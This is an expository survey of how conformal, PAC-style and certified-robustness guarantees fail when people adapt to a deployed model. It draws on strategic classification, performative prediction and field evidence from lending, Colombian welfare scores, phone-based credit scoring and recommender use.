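# Statistical safety guarantees that break when users adapt to the model

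## What a statistical guarantee promises, and when users can undermine it

A statistical safety guarantee is a theorem that a predictive model will fail less often than a stated rate if certain assumptions about the data hold. An organisation that wants to act on a model's outputs without checking each one can fix the rate in advance, at one failure in twenty for example, and use the theorem to choose a model setting that meets it. Many of these theorems require no knowledge of the model's internal workings, but most assume that the cases it handles after release resemble the cases on which its makers tested it. People affected by a model's decisions often have reason to change their behaviour, and a change in users' behaviour that the deployed model causes is called *adaptation*. Adaptation can make new cases differ from the test cases, and the theorem, though still true, then no longer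 applies.

Three families of guarantee share the conditional form. *Conformal prediction* replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one with at least a chosen probability. A *PAC-style bound* ("probably approximately correct") is a number, computed from a sample of data, that exceeds the model's true error rate with high probability over the draw of that sample. *Certified robustness* guarantees that no change to a given input smaller than a stated size can change the model's output.

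### A lender and its calibration set

A lender might want to approve any loan application that scores above a threshold, without human review. A model scores each application from 0 to 100 based on income, card balance, length of residence and recent requests for credit. A failure is a loan that the rule approves and the borrower does not repay. The lender will accept failures in at most 5 per cent of all applications.

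The lender first needs records with known outcomes, so for a trial period it lends to everyone who applies. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) points out that a lender that instead uses a model to decide who gets a loan can end up with records of only the loans the model approved.

The trial-period records are a *sample* of the many cases that could have turned up. The sample is drawn from a *distribution*, which assigns a probability to every combination of application and outcome. Nobody observes the distribution directly. The lender fits its model on most of the records and keeps 1,000 aside as *held-out data*. Because the model wasn't fitted to these 1,000 records, its performance on them fairly indicates how it will perform on new cases from the same distribution. Once the lender uses them to set the threshold, they are its *calibration set*.

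*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a recipe that the lender can apply almost directly. The recipe uses a nonconformity score, a number for how badly a candidate answer fits the model's prediction. The credit score can serve as this number for the answer "this applicant will default", since a default is more surprising in a high scorer. The lender records the credit score of each held-out applicant who defaulted and a zero for each who repaid. It sorts the 1,000 numbers and uses the 951st smallest as the threshold, because 95 per cent of 1,001 (the calibration set plus one new applicant) rounds up to 951. The 49 numbers above the threshold belong to defaulters whom the rule would have approved. By the theorem, the chance that the next applicant will be approved and then default is at most 5 per cent.

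### Who counts as the next applicant

The theorem holds if the 1,000 held-out applicants and the next one are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn independently from the same fixed distribution, like repeated throws of one die. A weaker property, *exchangeability*, is enough. Data points are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint probability. For example, draws without replacement from a finite collection are not independent, because each draw changes what remains, but they are exchangeable because every order is equally likely. In the lender's case, exchangeability means that if the 1,000 calibration applications and the new one were shuffled together, with outcomes attached and dates removed, nobody could do better than chance at picking out the new one.

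PAC-style bounds generally require a stronger assumption than exchangeability. They depend on sample frequencies settling close to the true ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that exchangeability alone does not ensure this, so their high-probability results assume i.i.d. data.

The lender's 5 per cent is an average over applicants. Suppose a fifth of them are first-time borrowers, with a failure rate of 17 per cent, and the rate for everyone else is 2 per cent. The overall rate is 0.2 × 17 + 0.8 × 2 = 5 per cent, so the guarantee holds even though failures are more than eight times as common in one group as in the other. With a few known groups, the lender can calibrate each separately, but it cannot do the same for each applicant. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when features vary continuously, a method that guarantees coverage (the probability that the set contains the true answer)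 at every feature value and for every distribution is no more informative than one that ignores the data and usually lists every possible answer. The average also depends on who applies. If word of quick approvals raises the share of first-time borrowers to half of all applicants, the overall failure rate rises to 9.5 per cent, even if the rate within each group stays the same.

A robustness certificate does cover a single case, but it guarantees only that changes to the input below a certain size won't change the model's answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, compute for each image a radius within which their classifier's answer provably stays the same. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the answer was both correct and provably constant within a radius of 0.5 for about 49 per cent of images. A change of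 that size could alter one pixel by half its range. The certificate doesn't show that the answer is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a classifier that returns the same class for every input would be certified everywhere and still be useless. For the lender, a certificate might establish that changing a given applicant's card balance by less than $200 would not alter the decision, but it would not establish that the decision was a good one.

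### The order of events

The lender's story runs in this order:

1. The lender collects records during the trial period.
2. It fits the model to most of them.
3. It calibrates the threshold on the 1,000 that it held out.
4. It releases the rule.
5. Applicants learn how the rule behaves.
6. Applicants change what they do.

The proof does not cover what happens after calibration. Its "next applicant" is one more draw from the trial-period distribution, in effect a person who applies as though the rule did not exist. The lender's real next applicant arrives after the rule is released, and the lender can extend the guarantee to that person only by assuming that the distribution has not changed. Machine learning has long relied on this assumption. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, observe that the field's usual formulation takes for granted an "immutable data-generating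 process". Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, replaced the assumption with a two-move game. One player publishes a classifier. The other, who knows the classifier, may then change their own features at a cost, and picks whatever change leaves them best off.

In the United States, a lender that refuses an applicant must reveal part of its rule. Under the official interpretation of the lending rules published by the CFPB, the federal regulator of consumer finance, the lender must disclose the principal reasons for the refusal, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors it scored. The lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, but most applicants can work that out for themselves. The notices are partly meant to help them do so. In guidance of April 2024, the CFPB described the notices as a tool with which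 consumers can "take steps to improve their credit status". In the European Union, a customer in Austria whom a mobile operator had turned down on an automated credit assessment won a ruling from the CJEU in February 2025. The court's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), sets out a right to an explanation that lets the person understand and challenge the decision. Even a lender free to keep its rule secret would gain only limited protection, since Hardt and colleagues point out that details leak and that outsiders can often infer a rule from its outcomes.

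Suppose that before release, out of every 1,000 applicants, 600 scored above the threshold and 49 of those defaulted, while 400 scored below it and 120 of those defaulted. After release, the lender starts citing card balance as a reason in its refusal letters. A hundred of the 400 borrow from relatives, clear their cards a week before applying again, and repay the relatives a week later. Their scores now pass the threshold, but their risk of default hasn't changed, so if they are typical of the 400, 30 of them will default. Failures rise from 49 to 79 per 1,000 applications, a rate of 7.9 per cent when the guarantee was 5 per cent. It also becomes easier to pick the new form out of the pile, because a recently cleared card is a clue.

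The calibration was correct. If the same hundred people had put their finances in order and all repaid, the count would still have been 49, and the lender cannot use the theorem to predict which of the two will happen. A PAC-style bound that the lender computed from the same 1,000 records could fail in the same way. A certificate would still be true of each form, but it covers a change of $200, and clearing a balance of $3,000 is a far larger change. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) warns that high certified accuracy at a fixed radius does not generally ensure robustness to other types of change, or to the same changes around inputs from a strongly shifted distribution.

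Applicants can also change without knowing anything about the rule. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) describe a bank that estimates a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

### Telling adaptation from drift, chance and reuse

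A lender that discovers a failure rate of 7.9 per cent does not yet know that adaptation is the cause. It may have been unlucky in its calibration data, since the 1,000 records are a random draw and a different thousand would have produced a slightly different threshold. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, while the coverage from any one set lands somewhat above or below the target. The spread is small with 1,000 calibration points. For a target of 90 per cent, about 96 per cent of calibration sets of that size give a true coverage between 88 and 92 per cent, according to *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024). For the lender's 5 per cent target, the formula in Angelopoulos and colleagues gives a standard deviation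 of about 0.7 percentage points, so a true rate of 7.9 per cent would lie more than four standard deviations above the target. More calibration data would reduce this sampling error but would not correct for applicants who have changed since the data were collected.

The lender's own analysts can also undermine the guarantee. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that an estimate from held-out data is valid because the model is independent of those data. That independence is lost when analysts try many models on the same held-out set and keep the best one. Choosing between just two models voids the conformal guarantee if the lender picks the one with the lower error on the calibration set and then calibrates on that set again. This literature uses "adaptive" to describe the analyst, whose next step depends on earlier results,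 while the population stays the same. The lender could therefore detect and fix this problem with fresh records from the trial period, but no number of those records would reveal the hundred borrowed balances.

Ordinary drift is harder to separate from adaptation, because in both cases the population really has changed. If unemployment rises and more borrowers default, the lender's guarantee fails just as it did with the emptied cards. The difference is counterfactual: the recession would have come whether or not the lender released its rule. Researchers call drift of this sort *exogenous* and a shift that the model causes *endogenous*. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, argue that real shifts are seldom purely one or the other, and they write the distribution in any period as a mixture,

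(1 − w) · D(f) + w · P,

where f is the deployed model, D(f) is the distribution that arises in response to it, P is a distribution that the model does not affect, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Both P and w may vary from one period to the next. With w at 1 all change is drift, and with w at 0 the model determines everything. The lender's own records after release show only the mixture. To estimate the two parts it would need some comparison, such as similar applicants in a region where it had not yet introduced the rule.

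The effort is worthwhile because slow drift and adaptation need different remedies. If the drift is slow, the lender can recalibrate on last month's applications and expect next month's to look much the same. But if applicants are adapting to the model, they will respond to the new threshold too. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which each retrained model fits the distribution that the previous model caused and soon needs retraining itself.

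Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) prove in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* that a shift between the calibration data and the new cases can push coverage below its target by at most the total variation distance between their distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. In the lender's case, 100 of 1,000 applicants moved, so the distance is at most 0.1 and the failure rate can be no higher than 15 per cent. The actual rate was 7.9 per cent. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) similarly shows that, for a weighted form of the method, mild violations of exchangeability reduce coverage only slightly. But the lender could measure the distance only after its applicants had moved, and a guarantee has to be in place before they do. For each family of guarantee, it therefore matters which premise fails when users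 respond, how far the failure rate can then rise above the stated one, and what other assumption, preferably one the lender can check, could replace the failed premise.

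## How users respond to a deployed model

To estimate before release how far its model's failure rate could rise, a lender needs some account of how applicants will respond. Researchers use two such accounts. *Strategic classification* describes a single applicant, who weighs the value of approval against the effort and expense of changing the application. *Performative prediction* describes only how the data as a whole shift with the model, without representing individuals.

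### Best responses to a threshold

In the two-move game of Hardt and colleagues, a user with features x who knows the published classifier f presents the features x′ that maximise

f(x′) − cost(x, x′),

where f(x′) is the value to the user of the decision that x′ receives and the second term is the *manipulation cost*. This choice is the user's *best response*. A user who would gain nothing by moving stays put. The paper opens with a school that selects students partly on the number of books in their parents' home, because that number correlates with success at school. Parents who learn of this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads, and going from 50 books to 100 costs them the price of 50 books. The true answer in this game belongs to the original features, so nothing the user does can change it.

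Suppose the lender approves every score of 60 or more. Approval is worth 1 to an applicant, and each extra point of score costs c. An applicant with a score s below 60 must pay c × (60 − s) to reach the threshold, which is worthwhile if s is less than 1/c points below it. If the loan is worth $500 to the applicant and a point costs $50 in interest and trouble, then c is 0.1 and 1/c is 10 points. Everyone between 50 and 60 moves to exactly 60, since more points would bring no further benefit, and everyone else stays put. After release, no one scores between 50 and 60, and a cluster of applicants scores exactly 60. (Hardt and colleagues score the two decisions −1 and +1, so crossing the threshold is worth 2 in their paper and the band is twice as wide.) The hundred applicants who cleared their cards with borrowed money could be such a cluster.

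Users respond differently under other rewards and costs. In a simulation of credit scoring, Perdomo and colleagues gave applicants a reward that rises steadily as their predicted risk falls, and a cost that grows with the square of the distance moved. Every applicant's best response is then the same shift, wherever they started, so no pile forms. A lender can therefore predict little about its data from knowing only that applicants respond optimally.

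### The distribution map

In performative prediction, Perdomo and colleagues use a *distribution map*, which pairs each deployed model f with the resulting data distribution D(f), instead of modeling how each individual responds. Strategic classification is a special case in which D(f) is generated by drawing an applicant from the distribution before release, replacing their features with their best response to f, and keeping their outcome the same. The map can also represent changes that nobody chose. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) says the two frameworks differ mainly in their assumptions, since performative prediction requires the distribution to change smoothly with the model, while strategic classification specifies what users want.

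*Sensitivity* makes the smoothness precise. A map has sensitivity L if, for any two models f and g,

W(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L · ‖f − g‖.

Here ‖f − g‖ is the Euclidean distance between the models' parameters. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. If L is 0, the data distribution does not depend on the model.

The measured size of users' response depends a good deal on which distance is used to compare score distributions. Suppose there are 10 applicants per 1,000 for every point of score near the threshold, and the lender raises the threshold from 60 to 61. Ninety of the hundred who used to move to 60 now move to 61. The other ten, who started between 50 and 51, no longer find approval worth pursuing and stay about 9.5 points below where they would have been. Ten who started between 60 and 61 now have to climb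 half a point on average. The average movement over all 1,000 applicants is 0.19 points, and a smaller rise in the threshold would shrink it roughly in proportion. Total variation distance depends on how much probability moves but not on how far, so moving the group at the threshold contributes 0.1 even if the threshold rises by a hundredth of a point. The response is therefore smooth when measured by average movement but abrupt when measured by total variation distance, which the coverage bound of Mahrous and Di Pietro uses.

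Once the data depend on the model, "the best model" has two meanings. Write Risk(f, D) for the average loss of model f on distribution D. Then

- f is a *stable point* if Risk(f, D(f)) ≤ Risk(g, D(f)) for every other model g;
- f is a *performative optimum* if Risk(f, D(f)) ≤ Risk(g, D(g)) for every other model g.

A stable point is a model that performs better than any alternative on the data produced by its own deployment. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes it as a model whose optimality those data cannot refute. An organisation can check whether its model is stable using records it already has, but to check whether the model is optimal, it would have to know what data every alternative would have produced if deployed.

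Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable point and the optimum can differ. Each person belongs to one of two groups. For someone in the favoured group, the model predicts success with probability 0.5 + t, and the true probability is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2t, where the last term is the effect of the prediction itself. For the other group, every term after 0.5 has a minus sign. The numbers are illustrative, and the loss is the squared error. The stable point is t = 0.25, where the model predicts 75 per cent and 75 per cent succeed. The optimum is t = 1/3, where the model predicts 83 per cent but only 77 per cent succeed. The average loss is lower at the optimum (0.183 against 0.188) because the exaggerated prediction pushes outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. An organisation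 that needs its stated probabilities to be true should prefer the stable point here.

Stability alone is weak evidence of accuracy. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which repeated retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. The same paper mentions a student who hears that she will probably do badly in an exam, gives up studying and does badly. The prediction comes true, but a different prediction might have led to a better result.

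In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a published economic forecast cannot come true, because an authoritative forecast changes the activity that it forecasts. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that a published prediction can come true if the outcome varies continuously with the prediction. If both lie between 0 and 1, the graph of the outcome against the prediction runs from the left edge of a square to the right edge and must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal. Without continuity the argument fails. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of an outcome that is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. No prediction comes true in this case, and a model that its owner keeps retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

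### Five kinds of response

A single map D(f) can represent user responses that affect a guarantee in different ways. These responses can differ in what changes and in whether an application with given entries is still as risky as it was before release.

| Response | What changes | Does the same application still carry the same risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Features | No |
| Improvement | Features and outcomes | Yes, if the changed features are what drives the risk |
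| Entry and exit | Who turns up | Yes, if people decide on the basis of features that the model sees |
| Outcomes altered by the decision | Outcomes | No |
| Dependence on past models | Any of these, after a delay | It depends on which |

Fybish and Susnjak call a shift that changes only the mix of features a *covariate shift*, and one that changes the relation between features and outcomes a *concept shift*. A lender may be able to correct for a covariate shift by giving more weight to old records that resemble the new applicants. Old records don't help with a concept shift, because none of them shows what a cleared card means now.

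Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish gaming from improvement by asking what outcome a person with given starting features would have if she changed them as the classifier leads her to. The classifier encourages improvement if the average outcome rises. In their example, a software company screens job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who contribute more in order to be hired will improve if contributing makes people better engineers, but they are gaming the classifier if skilled people simply tend to contribute more.

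Miller and colleagues show that knowing whether a model relies on causes or only on symptoms of skill is not enough to tell whether people will improve or game the model. In their counterexample, the classifier uses only a symptom, yet people improve because raising the skill and the symptom together is easier than raising the symptom alone. Their formal definition also counts any classifier that fails to raise the average outcome as an incentive to game, even if nobody responds to it. In *Gaming Helps!* (2020), the decision-maker uses people's responses to discover which features affect the outcome.

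**Entry and exit.** Users can also respond by choosing whether to apply at all. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) models a firm that screens job candidates with a classifier, then puts those who pass through an accurate but costly trial. Candidates don't know whether they will pass the screen, but the firm publishes the classifier's *precision* for each group, which is the share of candidates it passes who are qualified. If the job is worth 1 and the trial costs a candidate 0.6, applying is worthwhile only if precision is at least 0.6, so a group with a precision of 0.7 applies and a group with 0.5 does not. The chance of passing the screen doesn't affect this decision, because candidates who fail it don't bear the cost of the trial.

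Horowitz and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the firm can determine which groups apply by its choice of classifier alone. They also construct examples in which a classifier's accuracy on the people who apply is higher than, lower than, or equal to its accuracy on the whole population. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) has a gradual version, in which each group's share of the users changes with the model's accuracy on the groups. Even this gradual shift could break an average guarantee for the lender, as the growing share of first-time borrowers did.

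*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) studies predictions that change the outcome but not the features. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* uses the example of American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help, which raises their chance of graduating but leaves their past grades unchanged. Fybish and Susnjak give two hospital examples with opposite effects. A prediction that a patient will soon be readmitted triggers follow-up care that prevents the readmission, whereas a prediction that a patient will die can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, and the patient dies. Simple error counts are misleading in both cases because they record the useful warning as a mistake and the harmful one as a success.

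**Dependence on past models.** The original distribution map has no memory: the same model always produces the same data. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let each period's distribution depend on the previous one as well as on the current model. In one of their examples the data close a fixed fraction δ of the remaining gap each period:

dₜ = (1 − δ) · dₜ₋₁ + δ · D(fₜ).

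If δ is 0.3 per month, the lender's failure rate rises from 4.9 per cent to 5.8 after one month, 6.4 after two and 6.9 after three, and eventually reaches 7.9. An audit in the first month would therefore find less than a third of the eventual increase. In another example, some groups hear about new rules later than others and are still responding to an old model when the next one arrives. The delay varies greatly between settings. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, traffic can settle within hours of a new route recommendation, while loan applicants may take years to work out how best to respond.

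Later work has relaxed the assumptions about memory further. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the data to depend in any way on the whole history of models, and Lee and Zrnic let the map change over time.

### Cases that straddle the categories

If a borrower pays off a credit card to raise her score, the category her response belongs to depends on where the money came from. It is gaming if she borrowed from a cousin for a week, and improvement if she spent less for six months. If she emptied her emergency savings, her application looks better, but her risk of default may have risen. The application shows a balance of zero in all three cases, so the lender can tell which is typical only from later repayments. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that these may take several years to observe. Her response can also combine two categories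 if the higher score gets her a lower interest rate, which makes the loan easier to repay.

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) observes that preparation courses for the SAT, the American college admissions test, teach some of the material that the test covers along with tricks for answering its questions. A student who pays for a course therefore gets both improvement and help gaming the test, and the score does not show how much each contributed.

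When an app predicts a jam on the main road, some drivers take another route. They are not trying to change a prediction about themselves, but if enough of them do this, the jam never forms and the prediction is wrong. Whether the prediction has changed the outcome or the population depends on what the analyst counts as a data point. If the data have one record per road per hour, the outcome has changed, but if they have one record per car on the main road, the change is in which drivers are recorded. The case also falls outside the simplest models of altered outcomes, which assume that what happens to one person depends only on the prediction for that person, because each driver's journey depends on what the app told everyone else. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* uses it to show that performativity is wider than Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when it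 becomes a target, since the drivers are not targeting any measure.

### How rational are users?

Best response is a demanding assumption because it requires people to know the deployed rule, respond before the next one arrives, and calculate correctly. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, object that if people behaved this way, scores would cluster at thresholds, and often they do not. In American credit data from 2003, when 620 was a common cutoff for prime loans, the distribution of scores looked continuous. They concede that lenders use other information and other cutoffs, so the lack of clustering doesn't show that nobody adapted, but it is hard to reconcile with a population that best-responds to a single threshold. The distribution of scores on New York's high school exit exams did once jump at the cutoffs, but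 this was because teachers nudged scores upward during grading, and the jump disappeared after reforms prevented them from doing so. The teachers knew the cutoff and could control the score exactly, which few loan applicants can do.

Jagadeesan and colleagues also find that conclusions about stable points are fragile. In a one-score model, a stable threshold exists when everyone best-responds, but not when any fraction of randomly chosen people, however small, never respond. Strategic applicants all leave a range below the threshold, so the people who remain there have honest scores, and a lender with a high threshold would do better to lower it and admit them. At the lower threshold, strategic applicants become a problem again, and the lender wants to raise it.

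Letting costs differ between people doesn't remove the pile at the threshold. A person's cost determines whether she moves, but everyone who moves still aims for the threshold. Allowing approximately optimal responses lets people overshoot, but nobody falls short, so the gap below the threshold remains. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose instead that each person best-responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule, with random errors that differ from person to person. Some then overshoot and some fall short, so the pile spreads out and stable points return. In the lender example, if the hundred applicants' targets are scattered around the threshold with a standard deviation of 3 points, these applicants add about 0.013 to the total variation distance when the threshold rises by one point, compared with 0.1 when they all aim exactly at it.

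Other papers assume that users know less about the model. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), the organisation keeps its classifier secret and users estimate it from examples they can observe. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* quotes Izzo and colleagues, who say that people will hardly react to a model's exact parameters "unless the population being modelled consists mostly of data scientists". It also describes maps from the model to the resulting data that depend only on the predictions people receive.

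The organisation may also lack information, since it rarely knows how costly it is for users to change their features. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) has it learn from a sequence of responses without seeing anyone's original features, and *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) allows users to differ in how much they value each decision. A rough estimate of the costs may be enough. On spam data from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues found that their method beat a standard classifier when only a little gaming occurred, even with substantial errors in the assumed costs.

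An organisation that overestimates its users' rationality harms qualified people. If every applicant best-responds, the lender can offset gaming by raising its threshold from 60 to 70, because only applicants who started above 60 will find it worthwhile to reach 70. Those between 60 and 70, who would have qualified anyway, must then raise their scores by up to ten points or be refused loans. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) proves that, for a broad class of cost functions, every gain in the institution's accuracy increases the cost to qualified people of being accepted. Jagadeesan and colleagues add that, within a wide range of models of behaviour, assuming perfect rationality leads to the highest threshold.

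Performative prediction avoids these objections by making no claim about how users reason, but it still needs a map from the deployed model to the data that follows. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* reports no known work that built this map by deploying a series of models in the real world and recording the resulting data. Researchers generally specify the map themselves, most often with the best-response formula, which again assumes that users are rational.

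## Evidence that people adapt, and how strongly

A few studies have nevertheless recorded how people respond to a real rule, some with hundreds of people and others with millions. The most useful studies included a way to estimate what people would have done without the rule.

### Who moves when a threshold becomes public

In the early 1990s the Colombian government began allocating welfare by a poverty score. Interviewers went door to door in poorer neighbourhoods and asked about housing, utilities, schooling and income, and a formula converted each family's answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families who scored 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Some time after July 1997, the government gave municipal officials the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined the resulting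 records for about 18 million people in urban areas between 1994 and 2003.

Without manipulation, the share of people at each score should change smoothly across 47. Camacho and Conover estimated the size of the sudden drop at that score for each year. From 1994 to 1997 it was between 0.02 and 0.08 on their scale, too small to distinguish from zero. It was 0.87 in 1998, the first full year after the formula was distributed, and kept growing until it peaked at 1.68 in 2001. An auditor who checked the scores only in 1998 would have found a drop about half the size of the 2001 peak.

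Colombia also had a recession in 1999, which could have pushed families below the line without cheating. To rule this out, Camacho and Conover applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose respondents had nothing to gain from a low score. The distribution of survey scores is smooth at 47, even in 2003. Separating adaptation from drift requires this kind of comparison.

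Much of the evidence suggests that officials produced the cluster of scores just below the eligibility threshold of 47, although families best-responding to the threshold could create a similar pattern. Records from one municipality list about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods as interviewed on a single day, all with a score of 31 and identical answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Across the country, Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers, 97 per cent of whom scored below the threshold. The drop at 47 was also larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, which is consistent with officials trading eligibility for votes, although that estimate is based on only 132 observations. A model of applicants' manipulation costs would have missed most of this, because the applicants did not bear those costs.

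Households can produce the same pattern by themselves. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) document sizable bunching at a cutoff in Georgia's national welfare programme. Both cases are gaming, since lowering a family's score doesn't change how poor it is.

Before the formula was public, Colombian politicians had responded by having more people interviewed. Many people believed that an interview alone would qualify them for benefits, and the number of interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections, most visibly in 1997. This changed who appeared in the data. Falsified answers became common only once officials knew how the score worked.

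Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had altered scores. That is about a sixth of the records, so the alterations moved the overall distribution by at most 0.17 in total variation distance. If someone had calibrated a 5 per cent failure rate on honest records, Mahrous and Di Pietro's bound would have allowed that rate to rise to 22 per cent. The actual rate could have been much lower, but nobody calculated it.

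### What it costs people to change

The Colombian records come from one formula with one cutoff, so they can't show how the response would have differed under another rule. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) varied the rule deliberately. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded when they called, texted and used other apps, but not what they said or wrote. The app imitated those of Kenyan digital lenders, which score applicants on how they use their phones. People already game such lenders' formulas. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a later version of the study, recounts a press report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's formula over several months, then took $30,000 in a day.

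Each week the app offered each participant a payment rule chosen at random. In control weeks the payment didn't depend on behaviour. In other weeks the app paid for one action, for example 3 shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent in the evening. Drift in a given week would have affected every group, so a difference between the groups that week shows the effect of the payment rule.

For every extra cent offered per text, participants sent about 24.5 more texts that week. They changed their calling habits less. An extra cent per person called during working hours led them to call only 0.5 more people in those hours, and an extra cent per missed incoming call had no clear effect. These changes are gaming, because sending more texts doesn't raise anyone's income.

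The researchers then estimated how hard each behaviour is to change. They assumed that changing a behaviour by d actions costs a person ½ · c · d², where c measures the difficulty. Someone who earns b cents per action gains b · d − ½ · c · d², which is largest at d = b/c, so each extra cent produces 1/c extra actions. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, give these estimates of c in their online appendix, beside others that they derived by asking online workers and experts hypothetical questions:

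| Behaviour | c, from the experiment | Extra actions per cent offered (1/c) | c, from the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 | 3.8 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 | 5.6 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Calls made that went unanswered | 1.9 | 0.5 | 5.4 |
| Calls with people outside the contact list | 1.9 | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| Most texts received in one day | 3.5 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

In the experiment, the hardest of these behaviours was about a hundred times as costly to change as the easiest. The survey answers differed by less than a factor of two, so an organisation that asked people instead of testing them would learn little about which features are easy to game. Rough cost estimates from a survey may still be better than none. For a rule that predicts income, the typical error after disclosure in the researchers' model is $3.88 with a standard method, $3.64 with survey costs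 and $3.59 with measured costs. For a rule that predicts intelligence, the three methods have almost equal errors.

In the last phase, the app used trained prediction rules and offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed, for example, that they had a high income. Some participants saw the exact formula and a calculator for trying out different behaviour, while others knew only what the app was trying to guess. Disclosing the formula reduced the performance of standard rules by 23 per cent (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and that of rules designed to anticipate gaming by 9.3 per cent (standard error 4.2).

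These figures probably overstate the effect for an average prediction rule. The researchers preferred to test outcomes for which the standard and gaming-aware rules differed, and they acknowledge that this favours rules that are sensitive to manipulation. They had also discussed with participants how to change each type of behaviour, to imitate what people might work out over a longer period, so the response within a week came from people with some coaching. The rules for income were also weak from the start, since phone use explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in income.

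### Users who want the model to be right

People who use a music service want accurate recommendations, so they have a less obvious reason to mislead it than welfare applicants or borrowers, who want a favourable decision whether or not it is accurate. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether such users adapt too. They recruited 750 people and analysed 657, after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behaviour. Each person used a music player for two five-minute sessions. The player picked songs at random throughout, so only the instructions differed between groups.

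Before the second session, one group read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they listened. A third group got no explanation. People in the likes group rated 11.7 songs on average, against 6.4 in the listening-time group, and the third group fell in between. Half of all participants had also learned at the start that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. They rated 3.6 more songs than the other half, who believed the study was about the public's taste in general, and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds.

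Participants who read about likes may have taken the explanation as a request to click. But that would not explain why the listening-time group, which was told nothing about ratings, rated fewer songs than the group without an explanation. It also fits poorly with the effect of promised recommendations, because that promise revealed nothing about how the algorithm worked. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people act on their beliefs about an algorithm, and can do so within minutes. It is weaker evidence about commercial platforms, which seldom explain their algorithms.

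One participant gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated, hoping to hear similar bands. The motive was cooperative, but this affects the data in the same way as gaming, because a like no longer gives the same information about whether the listener enjoyed the song. About 47 per cent of participants described doing something similar on real platforms, but the researchers had ChatGPT classify the written answers in ten runs, and the share varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

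People who use generative AI also adapt to get better results. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani et al., 2024) reports a December 2023 experiment in which 2,059 people tried to reproduce a target image with an image generator. They had up to 25 minutes and had to submit at least ten prompts. Each earned $4, plus an $8 bonus if their best image was among the top fifth. The researchers compared models of different capability and summarized the response in the paper's earlier title, *As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts*.

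The researchers wanted to separate the gain from a better model from the gain from people adapting their prompts to it. In an invented example, old prompts score 60 on the old model and 66 on the new one, while prompts written for the new model score 70 on it. Six of the ten points gained then come from the model and four from the users. An evaluator who tests the new model only on the old prompts would measure 66, using inputs that people no longer write.

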